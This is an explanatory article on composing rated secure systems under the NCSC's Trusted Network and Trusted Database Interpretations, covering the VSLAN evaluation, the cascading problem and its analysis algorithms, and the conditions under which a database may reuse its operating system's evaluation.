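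A component can easily break this condition without being faulty. The Center described a D-component that grants access by host and recognises each host by the port it is plugged into. This is adequate if each port serves one host. If a builder later attaches a device that lets five hosts share one port, the D-component will give all five the permissions meant for one of them. The D-component still works as it did during the evaluation, and the new device may work correctly too, but the rating no longer supports any conclusion about who can read the files.

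Someone therefore has to know what the evaluators assumed and check it against the new network. The Center expected composition to require "significant engineering and system architectural consideration", and repeated this warning in the rules for fourteen of the fifteen component types. The exception was type M, for which it offered a strong guarantee that the network would support the mandatory policy if every direct connection between evaluated components followed the rules.

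The difference is understandable. An engineer can check a connection between two M-components by comparing the label formats and ranges at each end. For two D-components, the engineer has to work out what the two sets of permissions allow in combination, and whether that matches what the organisations agreed. The warning applies to fourteen types, including every type that combines mandatory control with another policy, so the guarantee alone is not enough to build a complete network.

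The Center also said that the resulting class indicates only a minimum level of security for the combined component. The composition rules do not cover whether that level is enough to separate Secret from Unclassified data; the Defense Department's separate guidance on environments does.

### A rated local area network

The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report, Verdix Corporation, VSLAN 5.0* (1990) describes how evaluators applied the appendix to a commercial product, the Verdix Secure Local Area Network (VSLAN). The evaluation began in October 1988, and the Center published the result in July 1990.

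VSLAN connects computers that work at different sensitivity levels. Each host contains a Verdix circuit board, and up to 128 boards share one coaxial cable. A security officer controls and audits the boards from a dedicated workstation. They do much the same job as the trusted interface units in the TNI's example of a network of untrusted hosts.

A host passes its board a datagram, a self-contained message with a sensitivity label. The board sends it only if the label falls within the range the officer has set for that host's outgoing messages and the destination is on the host's list of permitted receivers. The receiving board checks the label against its own range and the sender against its list of permitted senders. Because sending and receiving have separate settings, the officer can allow traffic in one direction only.

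The evaluators rated VSLAN as a B2 MDIA-component, which the TNI calls MIAD. It met the B2 requirements for mandatory control and the C2 requirements for discretionary control, identification and audit. Under the composition rules, these ratings also give B2. Stronger mandatory controls would not have raised the class unless Verdix had also improved the discretionary controls and the audit.

The letters D and I mean less here than a buyer might expect. VSLAN's subjects are hosts, and its discretionary policy controls which hosts may exchange messages. To start a board, a person inserts a physical key that the officer has programmed for that person and board. The key identifies only that person, who represents everyone using the host, so VSLAN cannot distinguish a clerk's messages from an officer's if they share a machine.

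### The network around it

The Center stated that VSLAN was not a complete network system. It could support a complete B2 network only within a suitable architecture, which the evaluators described as three nested regions. VSLAN is the innermost region, the trusted computing bases of the attached hosts form the next, and the users and all untrusted programs are in the outermost. An Orange Book class for the whole network would describe the protection at the outer boundary, between the hosts' trusted computing bases and the users. The evaluators examined only the inner boundary, between VSLAN and the hosts.

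VSLAN therefore left several tasks to the hosts. It controlled access to the network but not which programs on a host could read a message, so trusted hosts had to deliver each labelled message to the right program. For a discretionary policy that covered individuals, system integrators had to link each key holder's identity to a list of that host's authorised users and add suitable authentication in the higher layers of communication software. VSLAN did not acknowledge host messages or guarantee their delivery, so hosts that needed these functions had to provide them.

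The most important task left to the hosts was labelling. Every machine in the network had to interpret labels the same way, and the evaluators' informal argument for the security of VSLAN's formal model assumed that hosts labelled their messages accurately. A host that works only at Secret does not need to be trusted, because the officer can set its outgoing range to Secret alone, and the board will then reject any message the host labels Confidential. But if a host handles both Confidential and Secret, the board must accept either label. A faulty host could then mark a Secret file as Confidential, and VSLAN would deliver it to the clerk's machine without detecting the error.

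This is why untrusted hosts on VSLAN could run ordinary commercial communication software, whereas the assurance needed for the same software on a trusted host depended on what that host was trusted to do. A board with a given rating could be enough for one host but leave most of the assurance work still to be done for another.

### The evaluators' reservations

The rating applied to listed hardware and software, set up in the most secure way the manual described. For example, the network interface chip could also support the standard Ethernet interface, but the evaluated configuration excluded that interface.

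VSLAN encrypted all its traffic with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the federal cipher of the time, but the Center did not examine how Verdix had implemented it, because assessing encryption was outside the evaluation programme. The B2 rating did not depend on DES, because VSLAN did not use it to enforce its security policy. Customers with classified data at several levels had to protect the cable and equipment physically, to the standard required for the most sensitive data on the network. Although VSLAN could represent 16 levels and 64 categories, they also had to use it more narrowly. The evaluators noted that a B2 M-component could be used to separate two adjacent levels, such as Secret and Top Secret.

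The evaluators spent a week testing at Verdix's premises and returned for a day to confirm that the company had fixed the problems they found. They mainly repeated a sample of Verdix's 25 test scenarios and added tests under heavy load. They used simulators to test the full capacity of 128 boards. The simulators were a reasonable way to test VSLAN's own limits, but they could not show how 128 real hosts from different manufacturers would behave together.

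VSLAN also had a single point of failure. If the security officer's workstation failed, every board would shut down, so the evaluators gave VSLAN only "minimum" for continuity of operations under Part II of the TNI. They gave it "good" for detecting changes to messages in transit.

Verdix searched VSLAN itself for covert channels, and the results were reassuring. The company found four channels of the kind that B2 required it to analyse. The fastest could carry an estimated 7.1 bits per second, but only if several hosts cooperated and people at the receiving machines kept removing and reinserting their keys. Each time someone did so, the channel could carry at most nine bits, and VSLAN recorded at least one audit event for every bit. The other three channels carried less than 0.01 bits per second.

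These figures covered only signals between hosts that VSLAN was supposed to keep apart. Two hosts might be allowed to communicate while particular programs on them were not, and a covert channel between those programs would not appear in the analysis. The Center warned that connecting VSLAN to real hosts could create covert channels that nobody could find by examining VSLAN alone. Evaluators therefore always had to assess a network system as a whole, even if its components already had ratings. They could use the host-to-host analysis in that assessment.

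## Why can connecting two approved systems create a new risk?

Organisations often need to link computers that were planned separately. The National Computer Security Center gives the example of the US Defense Department and NATO, which enforce different policies and have no common authority, so their systems cannot form a single trusted network. The TNI treats them as separately accredited systems, whose officials agree in writing on what may pass between them.

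It takes the same view of networks whose parts differ in strength, such as the earlier example of two A1 and two B2 systems, where a single rating would be misleading. For all these networks, Appendix C of the TNI gives a rule to apply to each connection and some tests for dangers the rule misses.

### What a system may send to its neighbour

A system's accreditation range includes only the levels that the official trusts the system to keep apart and to label correctly when it exports data, so the range can be narrower than the set of levels stored on the system. A C2 computer may hold both Confidential and Secret files, but it has no reliable labels, so the official approves it for Secret only. Everything it sends out counts as Secret until a person reviews it and lowers the label. A B3 computer that holds Confidential, Secret and Top Secret files can have all three levels in its range,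 and its exports carry their true labels.

Under the Interconnection Rule, a system may send information at a given level only to a neighbour whose range includes that level or a higher one. If the neighbour's range includes only higher levels, the neighbour raises the label on arrival. A machine approved only for Top Secret can therefore accept Confidential messages, but it cannot even acknowledge them, because the acknowledgement would count as Top Secret.

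The rule allows the air base computer described earlier, with a range of Confidential to Secret, to exchange Secret files with the headquarters computer, whose range is Secret to Top Secret. The rule is easy to enforce because each machine needs information only about its immediate neighbours. If every system follows it, none will receive information above the levels it is approved to handle. But each approval involves accepting some risk, and the rule doesn't account for how those risks combine across a network.

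### Inheriting a neighbour's risk

Officials sometimes approve a system for a wider range than its evaluation class supports because they need it for a mission. Suppose the air base has only a C2 computer, and its official lets it separate Confidential from Secret anyway. The official has accepted that risk for the base. Once headquarters starts sending Secret files there, those files are at risk too, and the headquarters official may never have agreed to that.

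The Center called this the propagation of local risk. It suggested limiting the damage with one-way connections, manual review of transferred data, or encryption that isolates the weak system. On a shared network such as the Defense Data Network, managers could put systems that failed the security requirements into closed communities that could not communicate directly with the others.

Officials can find the source of this risk by comparing each system's class with its range. A different risk can arise even when every system has the class recommended for its range.

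### From Top Secret to Confidential in three steps

According to Millen's *The Cascading Problem* (1991), Stephen Walker and James Anderson each raised this danger at the Defense Department's 1985 workshop on network security. The TNI, which Millen helped write, contains the first published discussion of it.

Suppose an attacker wants a Top Secret file from headquarters but has an accomplice only at the air base, cleared for Confidential. The attack takes three steps:

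1. A Trojan horse at headquarters defeats that computer's protection and copies the contents of the file into a Secret file.
2. The headquarters computer sends the Secret file to the air base, as the Interconnection Rule allows.
3. Another Trojan horse defeats the air base computer's protection and copies the contents into a Confidential file.

Each official had judged one computer strong enough to separate two adjacent levels, but neither had considered whether the two computers together could keep Top Secret information from people cleared only for Confidential. The Center called this the cascading problem. It depends on an attacker breaking the systems involved, unlike some composition failures, which occur even when every part is flawless.

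The Defense Department already had a method for deciding how strong a single computer needed to be. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), known as the Yellow Book, sets a minimum evaluation class for each value of a risk index. In 1990 the National Computer Security Center adapted this guidance to networks. The formula is

Risk index = *R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>min</sub>

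where *R*<sub>max</sub> is a score for the most sensitive data on the system and *R*<sub>min</sub> a score for the lowest clearance among its users. Confidential scores 2 and Secret scores 3 on both scales. Top Secret data scores 5 rather than 4, because its loss would do "exceptionally grave" damage to national security instead of "serious" damage. The two computers then compare as follows:

| System | Most sensitive data | Lowest clearance | Risk index | Minimum class |
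| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters | Top Secret (5) | Secret (3) | 2 | B2 |
| Air base | Secret (3) | Confidential (2) | 1 | B1 |
| Both together | Top Secret (5) | Confidential (2) | 3 | B3 |

A single computer with this mix of data and users would need a B3 rating, but the attacker faces only a B2 system and a B1 system.

An index of 4 calls for A1, and the Center considered anything higher beyond the technology of the time. The index is a rough measure because it ignores how many users a system has and how many hold each clearance. The Center thought these numbers might matter more in a network than on a single machine.

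### Risk against resistance

Millen restated the problem as a comparison of two numbers. His risk index *R*(*a*,*b*) measures the risk of information passing improperly from level *a* to level *b*. It is zero if *b* is the same as *a* or higher, because information may legally flow that way. With the Defense Department's scores, *R*(Top Secret, Secret) is 2, *R*(Secret, Confidential) is 1, and *R*(Top Secret, Confidential) is 3. The risk index of an accreditation range is the largest value of *R* between any two levels in it.

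A system's penetration resistance is the highest risk index among the ranges that an official could soundly assign to it. Under the Yellow Book, a B1 system has a resistance of 1, a B2 system 2 and a B3 system 3. Millen treated the combined resistance of several systems as that of the strongest one the attacker must defeat. A cascading problem exists if an attacker can move information along a path whose risk index exceeds this combined resistance. The example has a cascading problem because the risk index is 3 and the combined resistance is 2.

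Millen's definition improves on the TNI's, which compares the range of levels the attacker crosses with the accreditation ranges of the systems defeated. Suppose headquarters replaces its computer with a B3 model but still uses it only for Secret and Top Secret. Taken literally, the TNI's definition would still count this as a cascading problem, because no accreditation range has changed. Millen's definition would not, because the attacker now has to break a system strong enough for the full range of levels crossed.

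### Two tests from the TNI

The simplest test is the nesting condition, which holds if, for every pair of systems in the network, the accreditation ranges either have no level in common or one lies entirely inside the other. A network that meets this condition has no cascading problem when its sensitivity levels can be ranked in a single order, as they can without categories. To leak information through two linked systems, an attacker needs a level that both handle. Under the nesting condition, one system's range must then contain the other's, so the attacker must defeat a system approved for the full range of levels that the leak crosses. Millen and Schwartz (1988) proved in *The cascading problem for interconnected networks* that the condition is sufficient and sometimes necessary.

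Headquarters and the air base fail the test because both ranges include Secret but neither range contains the other. The test does not depend on whether systems are connected, so these two would fail it even without a cable between them. A failure therefore means only that someone should look more closely.

The TNI's formal test, the Cascade Condition, does take connections into account. It uses these terms:

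- A protection region (*h*,*s*) is a system *h* together with one level *s* that it processes.
- A step leads from one protection region to another. Either one system sends data to another at the same level, or data moves between two levels inside one system.
- A path is a series of steps.
- *L*(*h*) is the lowest clearance among the users of *h*.
- *C*(*s*,*h*) is the minimum class that the environments guidance requires for a system with data at level *s* and users cleared only to *L*(*h*).

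The condition applies to every path (*h*<sub>1</sub>,*s*<sub>1</sub>), ..., (*h<sub>n</sub>*,*s<sub>n</sub>*) for which *s<sub>n</sub>* = *L*(*h<sub>n</sub>*) and *C*(*s*<sub>1</sub>,*h<sub>n</sub>*) is at least B1. These are the paths that could expose data to someone without the clearance for it. Each must include at least one step from (*h<sub>i</sub>*,*s<sub>i</sub>*) to (*h<sub>i+1</sub>*,*s<sub>i+1</sub>*) that meets three requirements:

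- *h<sub>i</sub>* = *h<sub>i+1</sub>*, so the step happens inside one system.
- *s<sub>i+1</sub>* does not dominate *s<sub>i</sub>*, so the step breaks the label rules and the attacker has to defeat the system.
- The class of *h<sub>i</sub>* is at least *C*(*s*<sub>1</sub>,*h<sub>n</sub>*), so the system is strong enough for the whole path.

The path from Top Secret at headquarters to Confidential at the air base requires a B3 system, because *C*(*s*<sub>1</sub>,*h<sub>n</sub>*) is B3. The attacker breaks the label rules once at each site, inside a B2 system and a B1 system. Neither is B3, so the network does not meet this requirement.

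The condition is exact, but it does not include a method for searching all the paths and assumes that every system has an evaluation class. The TNI therefore added an approximate procedure, developed largely by trial and error. An analyst takes each class in turn, groups the systems at or below it that can exchange data, and checks whether a single system of that class could safely hold the group's full range. The procedure seemed to err on the safe side only where every connection ran in both directions. By 1990 the Center considered both the condition and the procedure superseded.

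### Finding the easiest path

Millen's own method treats the search as a shortest-path problem in which each protection region is a point and each move between regions has a weight. A legal move, either over a network link or up to a higher level inside a system, has a weight of zero. An illegal move down inside a system has a weight equal to that system's penetration resistance. The weight of a path is that of its heaviest step, rather than the sum, because Millen took the resistance of the strongest system penetrated as the resistance of the whole path.

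With the points numbered from 1 to *n*, the initial matrix *P*<sup>0</sup> holds the cost of each direct move, or infinity if no direct move exists. The algorithm then allows one more point at a time as a stopping place:

*P<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>* = min( *P*<sup>*k*−1</sup><sub>*ij*</sub> , max( *P*<sup>*k*−1</sup><sub>*ik*</sub> , *P*<sup>*k*−1</sup><sub>*kj*</sub> ) )

The path with the lowest resistance from *i* to *j* that may use the first *k* points is either the best path already found or a new one through point *k*. The new path's resistance is the higher of the resistances of its two halves. After *n* rounds, the matrix contains the lowest resistance an attacker can meet between any two points.

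In Millen's numerical example, system A handles Top Secret, Secret and Confidential and has a resistance of 3. System B handles Secret and Confidential and has a resistance of 1. The systems are linked at both levels they share. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the resistance after the last round and the second is the risk index.

| From | To A, Top Secret | To A, Secret | To A, Confidential | To B, Secret | To B, Confidential |
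| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, Top Secret | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| A, Secret | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| A, Confidential | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| B, Secret | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| B, Confidential | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

A cascading path exists wherever the resistance is lower than the risk. That happens in no cell, so the network is acceptable.

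The connection has still made one attack easier. Before, an attacker had to defeat A, which has a resistance of 3, to move Secret information down to Confidential inside A. Now an attacker can send the information to B at Secret, defeat B, which has a resistance of 1, and send the information back to A at Confidential. The Secret files on A have therefore lost the extra protection of A's higher resistance. The connection still passes the analysis because the guidance requires a resistance of only 1 between those two levels.

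### When categories are involved

Once labels include categories, the levels no longer form a single ladder. Neither of two labels may dominate the other, and the nesting condition can then pass a dangerous network. Millen constructed an example with three systems, here called X, Y and Z, and two categories, A and B:

| System | Labels in its range |
| --- | --- |
| X | Top Secret {A}, Secret {A} |
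| Y | Top Secret {A}, Secret {A,B}, Secret {A}, Secret {B}, Confidential {B} |
| Z | Secret {A,B}, Secret {B}, Confidential {B} |

The ranges of X and Z both lie inside that of Y and share no labels, so the nesting condition holds. But an attacker can defeat X's protection to move information from Top Secret {A} to Secret {A}, then send it to Y. A program on Y can legally copy it into a file marked Secret {A,B}, since that label dominates Secret {A}. Y then sends the file to Z, where the attacker defeats Z's protection and moves the contents to Confidential {B}.

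In Millen's index for this network, the drop from Top Secret to Secret adds 2, losing category A adds 1, and the drop from Secret to Confidential adds 1, so the whole path has a risk of 4. X and Z each have a resistance of only 2, so the path's resistance is 2. Y may be strong enough for the entire range, but the attacker never has to break it, because the path uses Y only for a legal upgrade.

Leonard Monk, a colleague at MITRE, supplied a stricter condition that works with categories. For each pair of systems, either one range must contain the other, every label in one must strictly dominate every label in the other, or no label in one may be comparable with any label in the other. X and Z fail this condition because Secret {A,B} dominates Secret {A}, but Secret {B} does not dominate Secret {A}.

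### Why a safe network is not a safe part

Checking every computer on a very large network is impractical, but Millen showed that it is unsafe to save work by treating a smaller network as a single system when connecting it to others, even if an earlier analysis found no cascading problem within it.

In one example, system A handles Top Secret and Secret, and system B handles Top Secret down to Confidential. Connecting them creates no cascading problem, because A's range lies inside B's. Someone who treats the pair as one system will record a range of Top Secret to Confidential and a resistance of 3. When the pair is then connected to system C, which handles Secret and Confidential, the network still appears safe, because according to that record any Top Secret information that leaks must come out of a system with a resistance of 3.

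The attacker defeats A, which has a resistance of 2, and downgrades the information to Secret. The information then passes legally through B to C. The attacker defeats C, which has a resistance of 1, and downgrades the information to Confidential. The path's resistance is 2 against a risk of 3. B's strength makes no difference, even though the outside connection runs through B, because B only passes on a file marked Secret.

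Millen proved that a small network can safely be treated as one system in a larger analysis if every system in it that handles more than one security level has enough resistance for the network's whole range of levels. Any downgrade inside the network is then as hard as the single-system analysis assumes, because an attacker has no weaker multilevel system to choose. He compared this requirement to the "common level of trust throughout" that the TNI calls for in a single trusted system.

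### Would two weak systems resist like one strong one?

The whole analysis depends on rating each path by the strongest system on it. But an attacker who has to break two systems surely has a harder job than one who has to break only the stronger of them. T. M. P. Lee argued in *Statistical Models of Trust* (1989) that the difference could be large. He concluded that two B2 systems with independent sources of flaws may together resist attack about as well as a B3 system, or better.

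Gritzalis and Spinellis, in *The Cascade Vulnerability problem*, outline the calculation. Suppose *r*(*x*) is the probability density for a B2 system giving way after *x* units of effort. An attacker who spends *t* units on two such systems spends *x* on one and *t* − *x* on the other. If the flaws are independent, the density for the pair is

*r<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) = ∫ *r*(*x*) *r*(*t* − *x*) d*x*

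An attacker's chance of breaking both systems within a given budget is then at most the square of the chance of breaking one of them with the whole budget. If spending the whole budget on one system gives a one in ten chance of breaking it, the chance of breaking both is at most one in a hundred.

Lee's result, which Gritzalis and Spinellis describe as proven, holds only if the flaws are independent. Lee himself remarked that this is not easy to demonstrate in practice. Millen pointed out that the two systems may run the same operating system, or separate implementations of one flawed design, so an attacker may need to find only one flaw and use it twice. The attacker also doesn't have to visit both sites to install the malicious software, as the spread of viruses had already shown.

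Some people also objected that staff could carry a tape between the computers, and nobody had worried about cascading in that case. Millen replied that if staff did this routinely, it might be a reason to start worrying about those computers too.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different cases. If both machines run identical software, judging the pair by its strongest single system is nearly exact. If their designs are unrelated, that method is too pessimistic. Even then, Lee's comparison does not cover headquarters and the air base, because the guidance lets the air base use a B1 system. To tell which case applies, officials need to know how similar the two products' flaws are, and evaluating each product separately does not show this. The Center let officials disregard cascading over a connection if the systems' software and users had too little in common for an attacker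 to coordinate the two attacks.

### Remedies

If that argument is not available, an organisation can use a stronger system. Only one of the two computers at headquarters and the air base has to be B3, because the attacker must defeat both. The stronger computer must be somewhere the attacker has to force information down a level, which is not the case for system B in Millen's example of the small network.

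Another remedy is to remove the link, if the two sites can do without it. Encryption can sometimes achieve the same effect while keeping the sites connected. Suppose headquarters needs to reach only a distant command, and its messages pass through the air base on the way. If headquarters encrypts the messages and only the command can decrypt them, the air base computer can handle them as Confidential data. This does not help if headquarters and the air base need to exchange Secret files.

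Encryption can also hide a cascading problem from an analyst. Millen described two systems with the same ranges as headquarters and the air base, connected through a highly trusted encryption device at each end. The devices carry Secret files from one computer to the other, so an attacker needs to break only the two computers. A diagram of the physical wiring hides this because information seems to drop to Confidential inside the first encryption device, which makes it look as though the attacker would have to defeat that device too. Analysts therefore have to draw a direct link at Secret between the systems that can communicate through the encryption.

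The Center also suggested keeping unexamined software off the systems, or at least away from the network, because the attack needs cooperating malicious programs at both ends.

### The cost of choosing a remedy

It is fairly easy to check a large network for a cascading problem. Horton, Cooper and colleagues (1993) gave an algorithm whose running time grows as *an*<sup>3</sup>, where *a* is the number of security levels and *n* the number of systems. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gave a faster algorithm for cases where any two levels can be ranked one above the other. With a fixed number of levels, doubling the systems and links roughly doubles its running time, but multiplies the earlier algorithm's by about eight.

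*A shortest path network security model* (Fitch and Hoffman, 1993) generalised the approach to other measures of security. According to Gritzalis and Spinellis, this method lets an analyst count what an attacker spends in money or in both money and time. It also handles categories, which the 1993 algorithm by Horton and colleagues does not.

Choosing the best remedy is much harder, because one change may fix several paths, so the best choice in one place depends on the choices made elsewhere. Horton and colleagues proved that removing all cascading paths for a given cost is NP-complete, even under restrictive conditions. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind efficiently, and most computer scientists think none exists.

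Gritzalis and Spinellis presented Horton and colleagues' formulation of the problem, in which *c<sub>n,s</sub>* is the cost of upgrading system *n* to rating *s*, and *x<sub>n,s</sub>* is 1 if the organisation buys that upgrade and 0 if it does not. The goal is to minimise the total of *c<sub>n,s</sub>x<sub>n,s</sub>* while buying at least one corrective upgrade for every cascading path. Gritzalis and Spinellis proposed searching for vulnerable paths with simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it proceeds. They left testing it on existing problems to future work.

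This calculation requires a list of all the cascading paths. The usual algorithms report only one path between any two points, so correcting it may leave another in place. *A soft constraint-based approach to the cascade vulnerability problem* (Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan, 2005) describes a method that finds every path. In one of its examples, which has four systems, Top Secret information can travel from system E through F to G, but the attacker would have to defeat F, a B3 system. The attacker can instead break E to move the information down to Secret, pass it through H, and break G to move it down to Confidential. H is a C2 machine that handles only Secret data, so it has no levels to separate. It works correctly, but its links complete the cascading path.

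Listing every path is itself NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as the NP-complete problems. Once the list exists, Bistarelli and colleagues can quickly find a set of links whose removal makes the network safe, where restoring any one link would bring a path back. A smaller set may also work. In another of their examples, five links, L1 to L5, join six systems, and each pair of neighbouring links forms a cascading path. L1, L3 and L5 are one such set, but removing only L2 and L4 also breaks every path.

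The abstract describes the method as breaking "a minimal number" of links, which a reader could easily take to mean the smallest possible number. Finding the smallest set of links to break is NP-complete, even with the full list of paths. In the six-system example, an organisation that accepted the first safe answer could break three connections when breaking two would have been enough.

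## Can a database reuse the rating of its operating system?

An air base that installs a database on a rated operating system is also combining two separately built products, but one runs on top of the other instead of beside it. There was no accepted way to assess the parts of such a system separately and combine the results, so the National Computer Security Center took a cautious approach. The TDI defines which parts evaluators may assess separately and sets six conditions that a system must meet first. It then goes through the Orange Book's requirements and identifies those that still require examining the whole system.

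If a system meets every condition, evaluators can cite the analysis behind the operating system's rating instead of repeating it. The database still does not inherit the rating itself. The Center would rate only complete systems, never a database package alone.

### A reference monitor in each layer

The TDI calls a separately assessable part a TCB subset. Formally, a TCB subset *M* is a set of software, firmware and hardware (any of which may be absent) that controls the access of a set of subjects *S* to a set of objects *O* under a stated policy *P*. Like any reference monitor, *M* must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse completely, although the Center applied the last requirement less strictly below B3.

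The only change from the usual definition is that *M* need not include hardware. It can build its objects from resources that lower layers provide, as long as the designers list those layers.

At the air base, the operating system is the lower layer. Its subjects are running programs, its objects are files, and its policy consists of the label rules and the files' access lists. The database is the upper layer. It stores many records in each file, and its policy determines which users may see each record.

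Marvin Schaefer and Roger Schell had earlier proposed extending a trusted computing base with further layers. In a technical report that supplemented the TDI, Doshi, Jajodia and colleagues (1996) credit Shockley and Schell with refining this idea in 1988 and introducing the term "TCB subset". Much of the TDI is based on the 1988 paper.

Layers are easier to reason about than the TNI's partitions, which sit side by side and jointly enforce one policy. Tinto (1992), in *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, points out that each layer enforces a complete policy over its own objects. The operating system treats the database like any other untrusted program. Tinto concedes, however, that this case for combining layers is informal and rests largely on intuition.

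### The six conditions

Before evaluators assess the layers separately, the system has to meet these conditions:

1. The designers identify each layer's code, hardware, subjects and objects, and no object belongs to two layers. If the operating system and the database both controlled the same object, neither evaluation alone could establish who may use it. A database may pass a file through to its users unchanged, but evaluators then count it as two objects, and the two layers' decisions about it have to be consistent.
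2. The designers can trace every rule in the system's policy to the layer or layers that enforce it. Otherwise, each layer could enforce its own policy correctly while nothing enforced some rule of the whole.
3. Each layer contains all of its own trusted subjects. If a program may break the operating system's label rules, it must be part of the operating system layer. An evaluation that left it out would have missed a program able to undo the layer's protection.
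4. The designers state which layers depend on which, and the dependencies never form a circle.
5. Each layer runs in its own protected domains, which only that layer and possibly the layers below it can modify. On Multics, an early secure operating system that ordered programs into rings of privilege, one layer could occupy rings 0 and 1 and the next layer rings 2 and 3.
6. The lower layers provide enough support for each higher layer to have the three properties of a reference monitor.

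### Why dependencies must not form a circle

The Center wrote *sM* for the specification of layer *M* and *vM* for the engineering argument that *M* meets it. It defined layer *A* as dependent on layer *B* if *vA* assumes that *B* meets *sB*.

A component can exchange data with another without depending on it. Suppose a mail server stores its messages in a database on another machine. Data travels both ways, but only the mail server depends on the other product. The database's specification covers its response to any request, so one can argue that the database is correct without mentioning mail. Two airlines' reservation systems can exchange bookings without either depending on the other, if each system's specification covers every sequence of bits it might receive.

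The Center then changed the airline example to show what a circle does. System *A* stores flights to and from the United States, and system *B* stores flights to and from Europe. Each promises itineraries that leave enough time to change planes, and for this it uses the other's data. The two arguments then have this form:

*vA*: if *B* is correct, then *A* is correct.

*vB*: if *A* is correct, then *B* is correct.

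Both statements can be true even when both systems are wrong. If *A* stores local times and *B* stores Greenwich Mean Time, any itinerary that combines their data will be wrong, even though each argument is valid. If the layers are strictly ordered, evaluators can start at the bottom, where the argument needs no assumptions about other layers, and work upwards.

### What the operating system has to guarantee

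The database keeps its own access lists in files that the operating system provides, so its makers cannot show from their design alone that the lists are safe from tampering. They have to rely on the operating system to stop other programs from altering the files and to avoid corrupting the files itself, for example by letting stray data into them as it reorganises memory.

Evaluators and designers first agree on a list of operating system mechanisms that may be used in arguing that the database meets the requirements. The evaluators check that those mechanisms work, with the assurance required for the class sought for the whole system. They then try to complete the argument using only those mechanisms. If they cannot tell whether the database meets the requirements, they withdraw their provisional approval, and the evaluators and designers may add another mechanism to the list and try again.

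The Center required one team to evaluate the whole system. The team could include new people to cover a previously evaluated operating system, but it had to stay together until the system received its rating, because a late finding about one layer could reopen questions about another. Evaluation by parts avoided repeated work, but separate teams could not assess the layers and simply exchange reports.

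### What evaluators can check layer by layer

The Center considered each Orange Book requirement in turn and asked whether the whole system would necessarily satisfy it if every layer did. The answers divide as follows:

| Area | Separate checks are enough | The whole system needs examination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security policy | Discretionary and mandatory access control, clearing storage before reuse, most labelling | Telling users the sensitivity level of their session |
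| Accountability | None | Identifying users, trusted path, audit |
| Assurance | Most of the internal structure, hardware integrity checks, configuration management | Separate domains and address spaces, covert channel analysis, security testing, administration, recovery after a crash, secure delivery, agreement between the layers' models and the system's policy |
| Documentation | Users' guides, policy models, top-level specifications | Administrators' manuals, test documentation, most other design documents |

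Most of the right-hand column concerns tasks that the layers perform jointly. For instance, the clerk may have one user name in the operating system and another in the database, so administrators need a way to match the two audit logs. After a crash, each layer may recover correctly by itself, but the two must also be consistent with each other.

The TDI always lists covert channel analysis and security testing as requirements for the whole system, which it defines as requirements that separate analysis of each layer cannot satisfy. But it also states that separate work on each layer is enough for these two if the system meets all six conditions. Otherwise, evaluators have to test the complete trusted computing base and search it for covert channels, even if they already have results for every layer.

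Tinto explains why the conditions matter. Evaluators of an operating system assume that any program running on it may be hostile, so they attack the system through its interface and search for covert channels there. An unprivileged database can reach the operating system only through that interface and under the same restrictions, so it can do nothing worse than the evaluators have already allowed for. If their analysis was complete, adding the database cannot invalidate it.

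That reasoning fails if the database has a privilege that ordinary programs lack. Suppose the database may write Secret data into Confidential files. It can then put secrets where the clerk can read them, so the speeds that evaluators measured for the operating system's covert channels no longer limit how fast secrets can reach the clerk. The earlier penetration tests also do not show that the combined system is secure, because they tried attacks by programs that had to obey the label rules.

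### Three designs for one database

Suppose the base has a B2 operating system and needs a database of supply records, some Secret and some Confidential. The TDI describes three ways to build and evaluate such a system.

The Center let any vendor ask evaluators to ignore the layers and assess the two products as a single system. With only one layer, the six conditions either hold automatically or become ordinary Orange Book requirements. But the database company must then supply evidence about another company's product, and Tinto noted that it might be legally barred from releasing that evidence.

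The company can instead write the database as an unprivileged layer. Each part of it runs at a single level, with Secret records in Secret files and Confidential records in Confidential files. The clerk's queries go to a database process running at Confidential, which cannot open the Secret files even if its code is flawed. The database adds only discretionary control, such as a rule that the clerk may see fuel records but not weapons records.

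If this design meets all six conditions, evaluators examine the database's own controls and the requirements for the whole system. They test whether the database can withstand attacks by its users, but need not repeat the operating system's penetration tests or the search for covert channels. If the database enforced a mandatory policy of its own, such as one protecting data from unauthorised changes, they would have to search it for covert channels too.

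Trusted Oracle7, a version of Oracle's database with sensitivity labels, had a mode much like this. The operating system enforced all the mandatory control. An administrator had to create a separate database for each level, so the mode suited only installations with few levels. Tables with the same name and columns in each database could together serve as one multilevel table. Leaving the mandatory control to the operating system avoids the problem of trusted subjects, but it does not by itself satisfy the other conditions.

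In the remaining design, one database holds both Secret and Confidential records and keeps them apart itself. This requires exemptions from the operating system's label rules, which make the database a trusted subject. Trusted Oracle7's other mode, which Oracle described as a trusted subject architecture, worked this way. The running database had the highest label of any data it held, users at lower levels connected through it, and it could selectively bypass the operating system's controls.

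This design fails the condition on trusted subjects, because a program that is allowed to break the operating system's rules lies outside the operating system layer. If a bug in the database sends a Secret record to the clerk, the operating system will not stop it. The Center concluded that evaluators could not predict the database's effect from the operating system's interface and the trusted code alone, and had to assess the two products together. They might still keep much of the earlier local analysis of the operating system, but they would have to study the particular system to find out how much.

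### Where the savings come from and how a vendor can lose them

The unprivileged design is most useful when companies combine the same products in several ways. If two rivals each build a database for the same rated operating system, evaluators can cite the operating system's local analysis both times. They can cite it again if a company later adds an electronic mail service beside the database, as long as neither depends on the other. If a company moves its database to another operating system, it can cite the existing analysis of the database, but evaluators must still examine the new operating system and the requirements for the whole system.

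All of this assumes that the operating system hasn't changed since its evaluation. The Center knew of no theory or experience that could predict the effect of an arbitrary change, so it treated the rating of an altered product as unknown. If a database company changed the operating system, it also had to supply the missing evidence about that system. In a well-structured system, the company might show that a change inside one module affected nothing else.

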